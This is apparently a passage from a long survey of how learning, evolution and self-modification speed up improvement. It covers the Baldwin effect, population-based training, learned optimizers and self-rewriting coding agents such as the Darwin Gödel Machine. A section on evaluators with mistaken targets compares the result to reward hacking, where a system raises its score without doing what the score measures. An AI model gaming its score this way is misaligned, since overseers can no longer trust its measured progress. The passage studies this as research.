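However, the condition on λ is stricter than most practical purposes require, because it concerns the distant future. Learning at λ = 0.05 fails the condition but reduces regret to one percent of its original level in about 45 generations. Selection alone would typically overtake it only after some 300 generations, when both populations have less than a trillionth of their original regret.

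### Learning that offspring do not inherit

The three mechanisms leave out an intermediate case, in which individuals learn but pass on only their genes. Even then, learning can guide evolution. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Hinton and Nowlan were the first to demonstrate the size of the effect on a computer, in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

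Their simulated organisms had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one pattern brought any benefit. Each gene either fixed a connection as present or absent, or left it open. An organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its open connections and kept the right pattern if it found it. Organisms that found it sooner had more offspring.

An organism with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has about a 62 percent chance of finding the pattern during its life. Without learning, ten correct genes would give no advantage, because even 19 out of 20 scored no better than none. With learning, each additional correct gene improves an organism's chances, so selection gradually replaces the open genes with correct ones. According to *How to Shift Bias*, a population of 1,000 reached an average fitness of about 11.6 after 50 generations, on a scale from 1 to 20. Without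 learning it would have stayed at about 1. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) reports that when the same algorithm ran until the population was genetically uniform, learning made the population about a million times more likely to settle on the right pattern.

The size of the speed-up depends on whether one counts organisms or guesses. Fifty generations of 1,000 organisms make 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million or so possible patterns. But those organisms could make up to 50 million guesses, enough to try every pattern many times. Hinton and Nowlan justify counting organisms by arguing that a learning trial takes much less time and energy than producing a new organism. That is reasonable for animals, but in a program a guess may take as much computation as a new candidate. The full title of *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014)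 describes the speed-up as an illusion with "computational roots". Hinton and Nowlan limit the effect to problems that are hard to solve by evolution without learning.

The Baldwin effect differs from Lamarckian inheritance because nothing an organism learns goes back into its genes, as Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning*. Selection still has to find the correct genes. Hinton and Nowlan point out that transferring learned traits directly into the genes would be very hard to compute in general, because one would have to work backwards from a trait, through development and learning, to the genetic changes that would produce it. A learning program can skip this step because it can copy its weights or edited instructions straight into its successor. Inherited learning is therefore a more natural assumption for software than for animals.

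### How many variants to try

More variants always raise the agent's rate, but each one adds less than the last. In the worked example no variant can close more than half the gap, so the search term cannot exceed −2 log(1 − 0.5), or 1.39. If a single variant could close the whole gap (ρ = 1), the search term would have no ceiling, because Gₙ would equal 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which keeps growing, though only about as fast as log *n*.

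Lo and Zhao assign a cost of one unit to each generation of learning, plus *c* for each variant. The table uses their example with *c* = 0.05, and its last column shows their simulated times multiplied by the cost per generation.

| Variants per generation | Long-run rate | Generations to one percent | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
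| 5 | 1.30 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 3.7 | 7.4 |

Testing five variants per generation uses the fewest resources, but testing two uses almost as few, and most of the reduction comes from the first variant. If the agent has to test variants one after another, so that larger generations take longer, five is also the fastest number in clock time. With unlimited parallel machines, adding more variants always makes the process faster.

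The best number depends on how well the agent learns and how much of the gap a variant can close. When learning closes 60 percent of the gap in each generation instead of 10 percent, the best number falls from five to two. When a variant can close at most half a percent of the gap, the agent does best not to search at all. Lo and Zhao treat a problem as harder when variants can close less of the gap, and conclude that an agent may sensibly search less on harder problems.

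### What the ranking assumes

The Darwinian population in this model has no mutation, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge in a footnote. It contains two behaviors and can never produce a third, so if nobody is adapted at the start, it never adapts. Because the population undergoes selection without generating new variation, it is a poor model of blind variation and selection.

In *Variety Is the Spice of Life*, Brennan, Lo and Zhang (2018) study the version with mutation, in which a small fraction of offspring switch at random to another behavior. Every behavior then remains present indefinitely. Mutation would limit the seed penalty, since the right behavior could never become much rarer than the rate at which mutation produces it. It could also supply intermediate behaviors, such as *f* = 0.5, that are already better than the old one. But some offspring of well-adapted parents would mutate away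 from the optimum, so regret would never quite reach zero.

The agent's variants have the opposite advantage, because every one of them moves toward the optimum and only the distance is random. Lo and Zhao state this as an assumption. A blind change to a single number, however, is as likely to lower it as to raise it. If half the variants move away from the optimum and the agent keeps the parent whenever they do, search with one variant per generation contributes half as much, and the rate falls from 0.824 to about 0.518. Reaching one percent takes just under 10 generations instead of 6.2. The agent still beats inherited learning alone, but much of its lead came from always moving toward the optimum.

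Three such coin-flip variants per generation give a rate of 0.88, slightly better than one variant that always moves the right way. The most efficient number of variants rises from five to seven. The agent may therefore need to search more when a problem is harder because fewer attempts go in the right direction. This is the opposite of the conclusion for problems that are hard because each attempt has a short reach.

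Real programs have many parts to change, and a random edit helps much less than half the time. If one variant in 1,000 moved the right way, a single variant would raise the learning rate of 0.211 by only 0.0006. It would take about 1,500 blind variants per generation to match one that always moved the right way.

The same formula also gives the missing comparison, blind variation with selection. If there is no learning and each generation produces one variant in a random direction with the same reach as before, the rate is 0.307 and regret falls to one percent in about 16 generations. Inherited learning takes 22, and it would have to close more than 14 percent of the gap per generation to be faster. The model helps blind search by assuming that an evaluator compares parent and variant without error and that the steps shrink in proportion to the remaining gap. An evolution strategy has to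 adapt its step size to achieve this shrinking. Still, the ranking of the mechanisms evidently depends as much on the numbers chosen for them as on the kind of mechanism.

"Agent-directed" is also a stronger term than the model justifies. The agent chooses only the number of variants to try, *n*, which stays the same from one generation to the next. It cannot improve λ or ρ. All three mechanisms fit the definition of having a fixed improver, and the third adds well-informed proposals to the second without adding self-modification. If learning itself improved, with λ rising from 0.10 by 0.01 per generation, the Lamarckian population would reach one percent in 14 generations instead of 22. Lo and Zhao leave feedback of this kind to future research.

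The environment in the model changes once and then stays fixed, which favors fast learners. If *p* instead alternated between 0.4 and 0.6 every generation, a lineage that adapted perfectly but one generation late would always have the wrong behavior and lose 0.081 each time, while a lineage that stayed at 0.5 would lose only 0.020. Xue, Costopoulos and Guichard study rapid reversals of this sort in *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* and find that picking the innovation that looks best now can do harm. Rivoire and Leibler also find that in some environments, variations that parents do not transmit can be more useful than inherited ones.

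### When the evaluator has the wrong target

The last theorem in Lo and Zhao drops the assumption that the evaluator knows which variant is closest to the true optimum. Search, evaluation and learning all aim at a mistaken value, while reproduction still depends on the real environment. The agent approaches the mistaken target at exactly the same rate as it would have approached the right one, so its progress looks identical by the evaluator's measure. However, its true regret stops falling when it reaches the regret of the mistaken target, and extra variants only bring it there sooner.

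In the worked example, suppose the evaluator's target is 0.5 when the optimum is 0.6. The agent improves at first, because 0.5 is better than its old behavior, and its true regret drops from 0.081 toward 0.020 but never below that. If the target were 0.3, the agent would get worse from the start, and its true regret would end up at 0.19, more than double its starting value, while its measured score kept rising. Observed cases of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, follow a similar pattern.

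Natural selection can still rescue the population, because the adapted lineage kept the right behavior and actually grows faster. But selection works at a rate of only twice the target's true regret. With a target of 0.5, that rate is 0.040, while the agent approaches its mistaken target at a rate of 0.824. The adapted lineage then needs about 450 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. With a target of 0.58, it needs about 11,000 generations, because the smaller error gives it a smaller advantage.

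The rescue also depends on some individuals having kept the right behavior where the evaluator couldn't change it. A developer who discards every low-scoring candidate would probably discard these individuals too, since an evaluator with a target of 0.5 scores 0.52 higher than the correct 0.6. Without either these individuals or mutation, the population would stay at the wrong target permanently.

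## Experiments with learned settings and learned update rules

The individuals in Lo and Zhao's model learn, but their ability to learn never improves. A machine-learning program can improve how it learns by adjusting the settings that control its own training or even replacing its update rule. Researchers have tried both with neural networks, which use a large set of weights to turn inputs into outputs.

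Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent. The program calculates how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that reduces the error. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of these moves. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and very slow if it is too low.

### Copying weights and perturbing settings

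A common way to choose such settings is random search, which trains many networks in parallel with different random settings and keeps the best one at the end. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that copies from strong networks to weak ones during training. Each network trains by gradient descent for a while, and then the program compares its score with the others. In one version, the program replaces the weights and settings of a network in the bottom 20 percent with those of a network in the top 20 percent. It then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continues.

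Population-based training changes the settings blindly, but the copied weights contain everything the better network has learned. It therefore combines blind variation with the kind of inherited learning that Lo and Zhao call Lamarckian. It is self-modifying only in a limited sense, because the procedure for copying and perturbing the settings stays fixed.

On three sets of games, the researchers compared the method with random search, using the same number of networks and training steps for both, so the two used roughly the same amount of compute. For translation and image generation, they compared it with schedules that people had already tuned.

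| Task | Networks | Without population-based training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 DeepMind Lab levels (3D tasks) | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation | 32 | 22.30 (BLEU score) | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | 6.45 (Inception score) | 6.89 |

The gains range from under 2 percent in translation to 23 percent on Atari. The translation settings had already been tuned extensively by hand and with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier runs to choose settings for later ones. Population-based training did slightly better than those settings in a single round of training, although it trained 32 networks at once.

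In random search, unlike population-based training, settings never change and no network inherits another's weights. A smaller experiment with 20 networks on four DeepMind Lab levels tested these two differences separately. The published scores for those levels average 58 for random search, 55 for copying weights alone, 43 for copying and perturbing settings alone, and 68 for the full method. The 13-point difference between the full method and copying weights alone is a fair estimate of what self-adjustment adds, because both versions pass on what the networks have learned but only the full method adjusts its settings. Four levels are too few to rank the weaker versions, but the full method beat random search on every one. Adjusting settings without copying weights may have done badly because settings that suit one network can be wrong for another at a different stage of learning.

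The theorems on parameter control predict that adjusting a setting helps most when its best value changes during the run, and the results of these experiments are consistent with that. Networks that used the method's final settings from the start did worse than networks whose settings changed during training. In translation, the learning rate started low, jumped by a factor of about 1,000 and then gradually declined, much like the schedule experts had worked out by hand.

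The method needs a large population. With 10 networks, it scored below random search on two of the four Atari games, but with 80 it beat random search on all four, scoring 9,001 against 6,506 on Ms. Pac-Man. Jaderberg and colleagues think small populations do poorly because the program always favors whichever network is ahead, so the population soon loses its variety. Even in the large populations whose family trees they drew, all the final networks in each population descended from a single starting network.

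### One learning loop inside another

Population-based training adjusts a few numbers, but meta-learning can learn the update rule itself. It uses two nested loops. The inner loop trains a learner on a task with the current rule. The outer loop measures how well the learner did, changes the rule, and restarts the inner loop. Ren and colleagues credit a 1991 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier with showing that a learning rule can be learned once it is written with adjustable numbers.

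The outer loop can mutate the rule and keep the better version, or it can calculate which way to change it. The calculation uses a meta-gradient:

d*L*/dη = (d*L*/dθₖ) × (dθₖ/dη).

Here η stands for the adjustable numbers in the rule, θₖ for the learner's weights after *k* inner updates, and *L* for its error with those weights. The factor d*L*/dθₖ measures how the error would change if the final weights were slightly different, and dθₖ/dη measures how the final weights would change if the rule were slightly different. A real learner has many weights, so the program adds up the effect through each one.

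For example, suppose a learner has one weight, θ, and its error is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ. The only adjustable number in its update rule is the learning rate, η = 0.1, so each update subtracts a tenth of the weight. Starting from 10, the weight falls to 9 and then to 8.1, where the error is 32.8. The derivative of the error with respect to the final weight is 8.1, and the derivative of the final weight with respect to η is −18. Their product is about −146, so raising η from 0.10 to 0.11 should reduce the error by about 1.46. When the two updates are rerun with the new rate, the error is 1.43 lower.

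A mutating outer loop would have to try 0.08 or 0.12 and retrain the learner to find out whether the change helped. This is a small disadvantage when there is only one number to adjust, but a rule may contain thousands, and the meta-gradient gives a direction for all of them at once. The meta-gradient is also informed, because reversing the evaluator's scores would reverse its direction.

Getting this information takes a lot of memory and computation, because the program has to trace the rule's effect through all *k* updates. The meta-gradient can explode over many updates, but stopping after a few favors rules that only help in the short run. The method also needs a rule that can change by tiny amounts. A program made of separate instructions has no gradient, because there is nothing halfway between "add" and "multiply".

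### Evolving complete learning programs

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used mutation to search for complete learning programs. The programs were built from 65 mathematical operations, most of them taught in high school, with no derivatives or ready-made machine-learning components. Each program had one part to set its starting values, another to make predictions and another to learn from the correct answers. In the main experiments, the search began with empty programs. It repeatedly picked ten programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made a random change to the copy, and deleted the oldest program in the population. A change could add or remove an instruction, alter one of its inputs or outputs, or replace a whole part with random code.

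The control was a random search that wrote each program from scratch, with the same total number of tests. So that random search could sometimes succeed, the researchers limited both methods to the operations and program lengths of known solutions. On linear regression, a very simple prediction task, about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-designed reference. Evolution succeeded about five times as often. Its advantage grew as tasks became harder, and once the data were nonlinear, random search found nothing acceptable. Both methods generate programs blindly, so the experiment shows the value of accumulated selection rather than knowledge, because evolution starts each attempt from a program that already works to some extent.

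The number of tasks determined whether the search found a fixed solution or a way to learn one. When the search scored programs on a single nonlinear task, the best program had the right weights written into its code. With 100 tasks that each needed different weights, hard-coded weights no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned its weights through backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients in a neural network.

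The researchers then gave the search more operations and small image-recognition tasks. The best program it found classified pairs of image types with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a two-layer neural network and 77.7 percent for a simpler linear method. They tuned both baselines with as much compute as they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved program, so the comparison was unusually fair. However, a two-layer network was already a weak baseline for image recognition in 2020. The search used 10,000 processor cores for five days, or 1.2 million core-hours.

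Selection also adapted the learning rule to the training conditions. A learning rate that declined over time appeared in all 30 runs with ten passes through the training data, but in only 3 of 30 runs with 100 passes. With 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added random noise during learning, a known way to avoid memorizing a small data set. None of the 30 runs with 800 examples did.

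Real and colleagues deliberately dropped the requirement, found in some older work, that programs should improve themselves. Their mutation procedure stayed the same throughout the search. The search produced better learning rules, but those rules were never used to improve the search itself.

### A reinforcement-learning rule found by gradient

The most successful learned update rule to date is in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes how a neural network, the meta-network, replaced the hand-written rule. The meta-network began with random weights, so the update rule was random at first. A large population of agents then used the same meta-network to learn in different environments. The outer loop estimated how well the agents performed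 and adjusted the meta-network along the meta-gradient.

In a hand-written rule, people decide what the agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will bring. The agents in this experiment also made predictions with no assigned meaning, which the meta-network could use in whatever way helped. Some of these predictions came to indicate large upcoming rewards, while others indicated how unpredictable the agent's later choices would be.

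Oh and colleagues discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. They tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games not used to discover it, then added those collections to the training environments and found a stronger rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which had not been used to discover either one. They report that the results beat or were competitive with the best existing methods across these benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with more weights and more data than those used in the discovery. Rules became stronger as the researchers added a larger number and variety of environments, which fits the earlier finding that searching across many tasks favors general ways of learning.

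People still deserve part of the credit because they designed the meta-network, decided what information it receives and specified which predictions it can influence. The search can find the best rule, but only among those the network can express. The evolved programs had similar limits. They handled one example at a time, so they couldn't use techniques that depend on comparing a batch of examples.

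The two projects don't show whether mutation or meta-gradients find learning rules faster, because they searched different spaces for different kinds of task. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain of a "severe lack of comparison" between such methods. Meta-gradients have the advantage of using more information from each training run. Evolved programs consist of instructions a person can read, which is an advantage over meta-gradients, though Real and colleagues needed considerable effort to understand theirs.

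### How the discovered rule copes with change

Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, independently tested Disco103 against several human-designed rules on small problems, with mixed results. In a continuous game of catching a bouncing ball, Disco103 scored 0.94 and DQN, a well-known human-designed method, scored 0.77. In a tracking task, Disco103 scored 0.73 and DQN scored 0.96. On a problem that requires long sequences of exploration, Disco103, DQN and another older rule all reached the same depth before they became unreliable.

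Luo compared the learned rule Disco103 with DQN in a simple catching game, reversing the controls partway through training so that the agents had to relearn it. Disco103 led by 0.516 on a measure of performance after the change. But both methods learn partly from stored past experience, and their stores differed in size. With stores of equal size, Disco103 trailed by 0.090. When Luo also emptied the stores at the moment of the change, it trailed by 0.315. Much of DQN's slow recovery therefore came from old experience that no longer applied, and a comparison that ignored this would have wrongly credited the learned rule for Disco103's lead.

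Disco103 also allows a test of self-adjustment within a single rule. The weights of its meta-network stay fixed after discovery, but the network has a memory that changes after each update and affects the next one. In a larger version of the catching game, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, agents scored 0.97 with the normal memory, 0.95 when the memory stopped changing after 400 updates, and 0.79 when Luo reset it to zero after every update. Most of the memory's benefit on this task therefore came from changes early in training. The test probably overstates the value of memory in general, because the discovery process shaped this rule to use one, and a rule discovered without memory might have scored higher than 0.79.

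The memory mattered most when rewards were unusually small. Agents with the normal memory played well when all rewards were scaled to between a thousandth and a thousand times their usual size. Agents without it played well only when rewards were their usual size or larger.

Transferring the memory to a new agent gave less clear-cut results. With rewards at a thousandth of their usual size, a new agent scored 0.90 if its memory came from an agent trained under the same conditions, but 0.53 if it came from an agent trained with rewards a million times larger. When that unsuitable memory was also restored after every update, so that the new agent could never revise it, the score was 0.02. Inheriting a memory is therefore safer when the new agent can revise it.

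### Optimizers that train one another

Disco103 helps agents learn, but it doesn't help the outer loop find the next rule. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robot learning, makes this distinction explicitly. A fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system, but the improvement is recursive only if the improver uses what it has gained to help make its own next improvement.

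The closest test of this with learned update rules is a short paper from Google, *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). An optimizer is a program that turns gradients into weight changes. Most people use a hand-designed one such as Adam. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a neural network, whose own weights are normally trained with Adam. Metz and colleagues removed Adam from the process entirely.

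The experiment started with ten learned optimizers whose weights were random. Each one trained ordinary networks on tasks such as image classification and language modeling. Its results were used to work out how it should change, and another optimizer from the same population made the changes. About every three hours, population-based training compared two optimizers on 100 tasks. It kept the better one, together with the optimizer that had been training it, and sometimes switched to a different trainer at random. An optimizer that improved could therefore go on to train the others.

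At first the optimizers made almost no progress, and some became unstable, because they were random and were training each other. After several days they matched Adam with its learning rate fixed across all tasks. Their training then sped up, and by the end of the ten-day run they had beaten Adam even with its learning rate tuned separately for each task. This pattern is consistent with compounding, in which better optimizers are better trainers and so produce still better optimizers.

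The experiment doesn't show how much the compounding contributed, because Metz and colleagues report no parallel run in which Adam did the training throughout. Learning curves often start slowly and then steepen without this kind of feedback. To see why the missing run matters, suppose the self-trained population gains 0.2 points a day for four days and 2 points a day afterwards. If training with Adam would have gained a steady 1 point a day, the self-trained population overtakes it early on the eighth day. If Adam would have gained 1.5 points a day, overtaking it takes more than 14 days, and a ten-day experiment would end with self-training behind.

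The feedback also didn't change the tasks, the structure of the optimizers or the population-based training used to select which optimizers to keep. People chose all of these. The final comparison with Adam used the same family of tasks as the training, so it doesn't show how well the optimizers would do on other kinds of tasks.

### How many uses repay the training

The ten-day run used 500,000 processor cores, for a total of 120 million core-hours, about a hundred times as much as one of the searches for evolved programs. Users of the finished optimizer don't have to repeat the training, so the training compute per use falls as more people use it. If an optimizer trained with this much compute halved the compute needed for each later run, the number of runs needed to save 120 million core-hours would depend on how large those runs were.

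| Compute for each later run with Adam | Saved per run | Runs needed to repay the training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 core-hours | 500 core-hours | 240,000 |
| 1 million core-hours | 500,000 core-hours | 240 |
| 100 million core-hours | 50 million core-hours | 3 |

An optimizer may save more than this if it also removes the need for tuning. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a learned optimizer on a larger scale, with no settings for the user to choose. It usually did better than NAdamW, a relative of Adam, even when NAdamW had been tuned on the same problem with 1,000 trials. Someone who would otherwise have run 1,000 trials of 1,000 core-hours each could save almost a million core-hours per problem. At that rate, an optimizer that took 120 million core-hours to train would save as much computation as its training used after about 120 problems. Someone who would otherwise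 have reused familiar settings would save far less.

Speed comparisons between optimizers often count training steps, as *VeLO*'s comparison with Adam does. But a learned optimizer has to run its own network at every step, so halving the steps saves less than half the compute. The larger uncertainty is whether the optimizer still works well on very large networks, where, according to the table, the compute spent training it is recovered soonest. The outer loop has to train a great many networks to improve one optimizer, so those networks have to be small, and very large networks are the least like them.

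Population-based training avoids this problem because it adjusts the settings during the same run that uses them. It requires no earlier computation that later runs must make up for, and it doesn't depend on new tasks resembling old ones. But it starts from scratch each time, so later users need as much computation as the first.

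## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

Training a learned optimizer takes a huge amount of computation. An agent built on a language model can change how it works with far less computation, because its harness, the code around the model, is text that the model can edit in minutes without changing its own weights. It is hard to show that such edits make the agent better at improving itself, because its scores can also rise when its way of making edits never changes.

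### Evolving the instructions for making changes

In *Promptbreeder* (2023), an early version of the idea, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues evolved instructions rather than code. The instructions told a language model how to approach a type of question, such as school mathematics. Each of 50 candidates contained task instructions and a mutation instruction, which told the model how to reword the task instructions. The program paired the candidates, tested them on batches of 100 questions and replaced the loser of each pair with an altered copy of the winner.

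Sometimes the program first asked the model to improve the mutation instruction, then used the new version immediately. A good mutation instruction could therefore spread along with the task instructions it produced, much as a good mutation rate spreads under self-adaptation. The request for a better mutation instruction stayed the same throughout.

Promptbreeder scored 83.9 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 80.2 percent for OPRO, a system that used the same model and one fixed mutation instruction. The two systems also differed in other ways, including how they chose training questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of self-modification. Fernando and colleagues tested that effect more directly by removing the self-modifying parts one at a time, which lowered scores in nearly every case. But the part that helped most was the model's rewriting of the original task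 description, which happens only once, at the start, so its benefit can't compound.

The proposals drew on the model's knowledge of language but made little use of the scores. In preliminary experiments, the model couldn't interpret the scores it was given and mostly copied existing instructions. When the model was given no worked examples, the best instruction the search found for the mathematics problems was the single word "SOLUTION".

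### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine extends self-modification from instructions to program code. The original Gödel machine requires a proof before each change, which is impossible in practice for a system like this, so in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test on a coding benchmark. They started with a single agent that ran on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting files, but only whole files.

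The system keeps an archive, which is a stored collection of all the working agents so far, and begins each iteration by choosing a parent from it. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

[1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + *n*)],

where α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is only 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of the tasks. The system therefore returns to weaker agents from time to time instead of always building on the best one.

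Next, a separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of one of the parent's failures, including the test results, and describes one general improvement. The parent is given this description as a programming task and implements it in a copy of its own code. Because o1 is separate from the parent, this part of the improver stays fixed.

The system tests each child on ten tasks and then on more if it passes. Any child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or admitting children to the archive.

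### What 80 iterations produced

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark.

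The winning agent's gain on Polyglot shrinks from 24 points on the 50 tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the rest. The winner's extra 7 points on them more likely came from selection. When a search keeps the highest of many noisy scores, the winner tends to be an agent that was lucky on those particular tasks.

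SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. These flaws make a score of 50 percent hard to interpret as a measure of ability. They matter less for comparisons between versions of the same agent, because every version uses the same model and takes the same tests.

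A programmer might have suggested many of the changes. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. It also began making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose among them. OpenHands, an agent that people had built around the same model, scored 51.0 percent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The search therefore roughly matched the best open-source design that the benchmark's organizers had checked, but didn't surpass it.

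Making several attempts also takes more computation per task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents generally cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study which found that automatically evolved harnesses may do no better than giving an agent more computation for each task. More computation might therefore have produced some of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench without any search.

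Some of the benefit carried over to other models and another benchmark. When the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the final SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent. The same final agent scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, although the search had never used that benchmark. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well to other models. With either of two Claude models, it beat the starting agent by just over 1 point, or about three of the benchmark's 225 tasks.

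### How much self-modification added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

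In the fixed-improver version, the starting agent makes every edit, even when the parent is a much better programmer. This version still uses a language model and the same kind of archive, so its proposals are informed. The comparison therefore tests self-modification but doesn't show how random edits would have done.

The fixed improver achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, about three fifths of each gain. Self-modification seems to account for the other 11 and 10 points. The evidence is better on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If runs with a fixed improver vary by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 10 points. But three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, and the table has a single figure for each control.

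Every version in the comparison also ran for the same number of iterations, but their budgets differed. The full run on SWE-bench cost about twice as much as the run with a fixed improver. For the same money, the fixed-improver run could have continued for longer, although its gains had already slowed considerably.

The share of children that can still edit code is a more direct measure of the improver's quality. On SWE-bench, 41 of 80 children (51.3 percent) could do so in the full system, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5 percent) under the fixed improver. This suggests that the evolved agents became more reliable at editing their own code.

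Self-modification without selection improved the agents very little. The version in the last row of the table always edits the latest working agent, even if the last change lowered its score. Its agents rewrote themselves throughout the run but ended only 3 points above the starting agent on SWE-bench and no higher on Polyglot. They also produced broken child agents as often as the fixed improver did.

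Zhang and colleagues use this version to show how much the archive helps, but it also removes selection by score. The version that always edits the best agent so far is a fairer comparison, because it keeps that selection and only stops the system from returning to weaker agents. It scores about 16 points higher than the other version on each benchmark, and the full system scores a further 10 points higher on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. In these runs, being able to return to weaker agents improved scores about as much as self-modification did, and selection by score improved them more than either.

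### Judging an agent by its descendants

Returning to weaker agents can help because an agent's score only imperfectly predicts how well its descendants will do. Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A system that edited only the best agent so far would have abandoned that line when the score first dropped.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues addressed this in 2026 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by their descendants' results as well as their own. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the system adds up the tasks solved and failed by each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 200, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its descendants solve 110 of 200. A has the better score on its own, but A and its descendants together solved 33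 percent of their tasks, while B and its descendants solved 54 percent, so the system would usually edit B.

The system chooses which agent to edit partly at random. For each agent, it draws a number from a distribution centered near the success rate of the agent's line, meaning the agent and its descendants, and it edits the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for a line with few tests, so a new line still has a reasonable chance of being chosen after a bad start. The system has less evidence early in a run, because it can judge an agent without descendants only by that agent's own results.

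### Giving the improver more evidence

Liu and colleagues kept this way of choosing parents but changed the information the agent receives before it edits itself. In the Darwin and Huxley machines, each edit is based on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also give the agent its attempts at two different tasks, or its failed attempt at one task together with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. These comparisons need no extra tests because the archive already contains the attempts.

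A comparison narrows down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose a task depends on ten features of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. After one failure, a random guess at the fault has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If a second task fails for the same reason and depends on only two of those features, the chance rises to 1 in 2. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, comparisons make a successful repair more likely. The proof assumes the comparisons are sound, and a real language model may still misread them.

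They then tested the Mendel and Huxley machines with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small language model. Both machines started from the same agent, and each was limited to 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The last two rows of the table show how well the agents that evolved on Polyglot performed on benchmarks not used in the search.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
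| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (60 tasks) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

These results, from a different research team and model, support the finding that this kind of loop can raise an agent's scores. They also suggest that better evidence makes each edit more useful. But both systems modify themselves, so the comparison doesn't repeat the test of self-modification against a fixed improver.

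Some of the differences are small. The 5-point gap on SWE-bench Verified comes from three tasks. On Polyglot, the Mendel machine scored 74.6 percent without comparisons between lines, which is lower than the Huxley machine's 77.9 percent without either kind of comparison. Either the remaining comparisons lowered the score when used alone, or scores vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

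The Huxley machine's results also show that a large gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Its agent improved by 27 points on Polyglot but scored below the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks in larger software projects.

### Making the improving code editable

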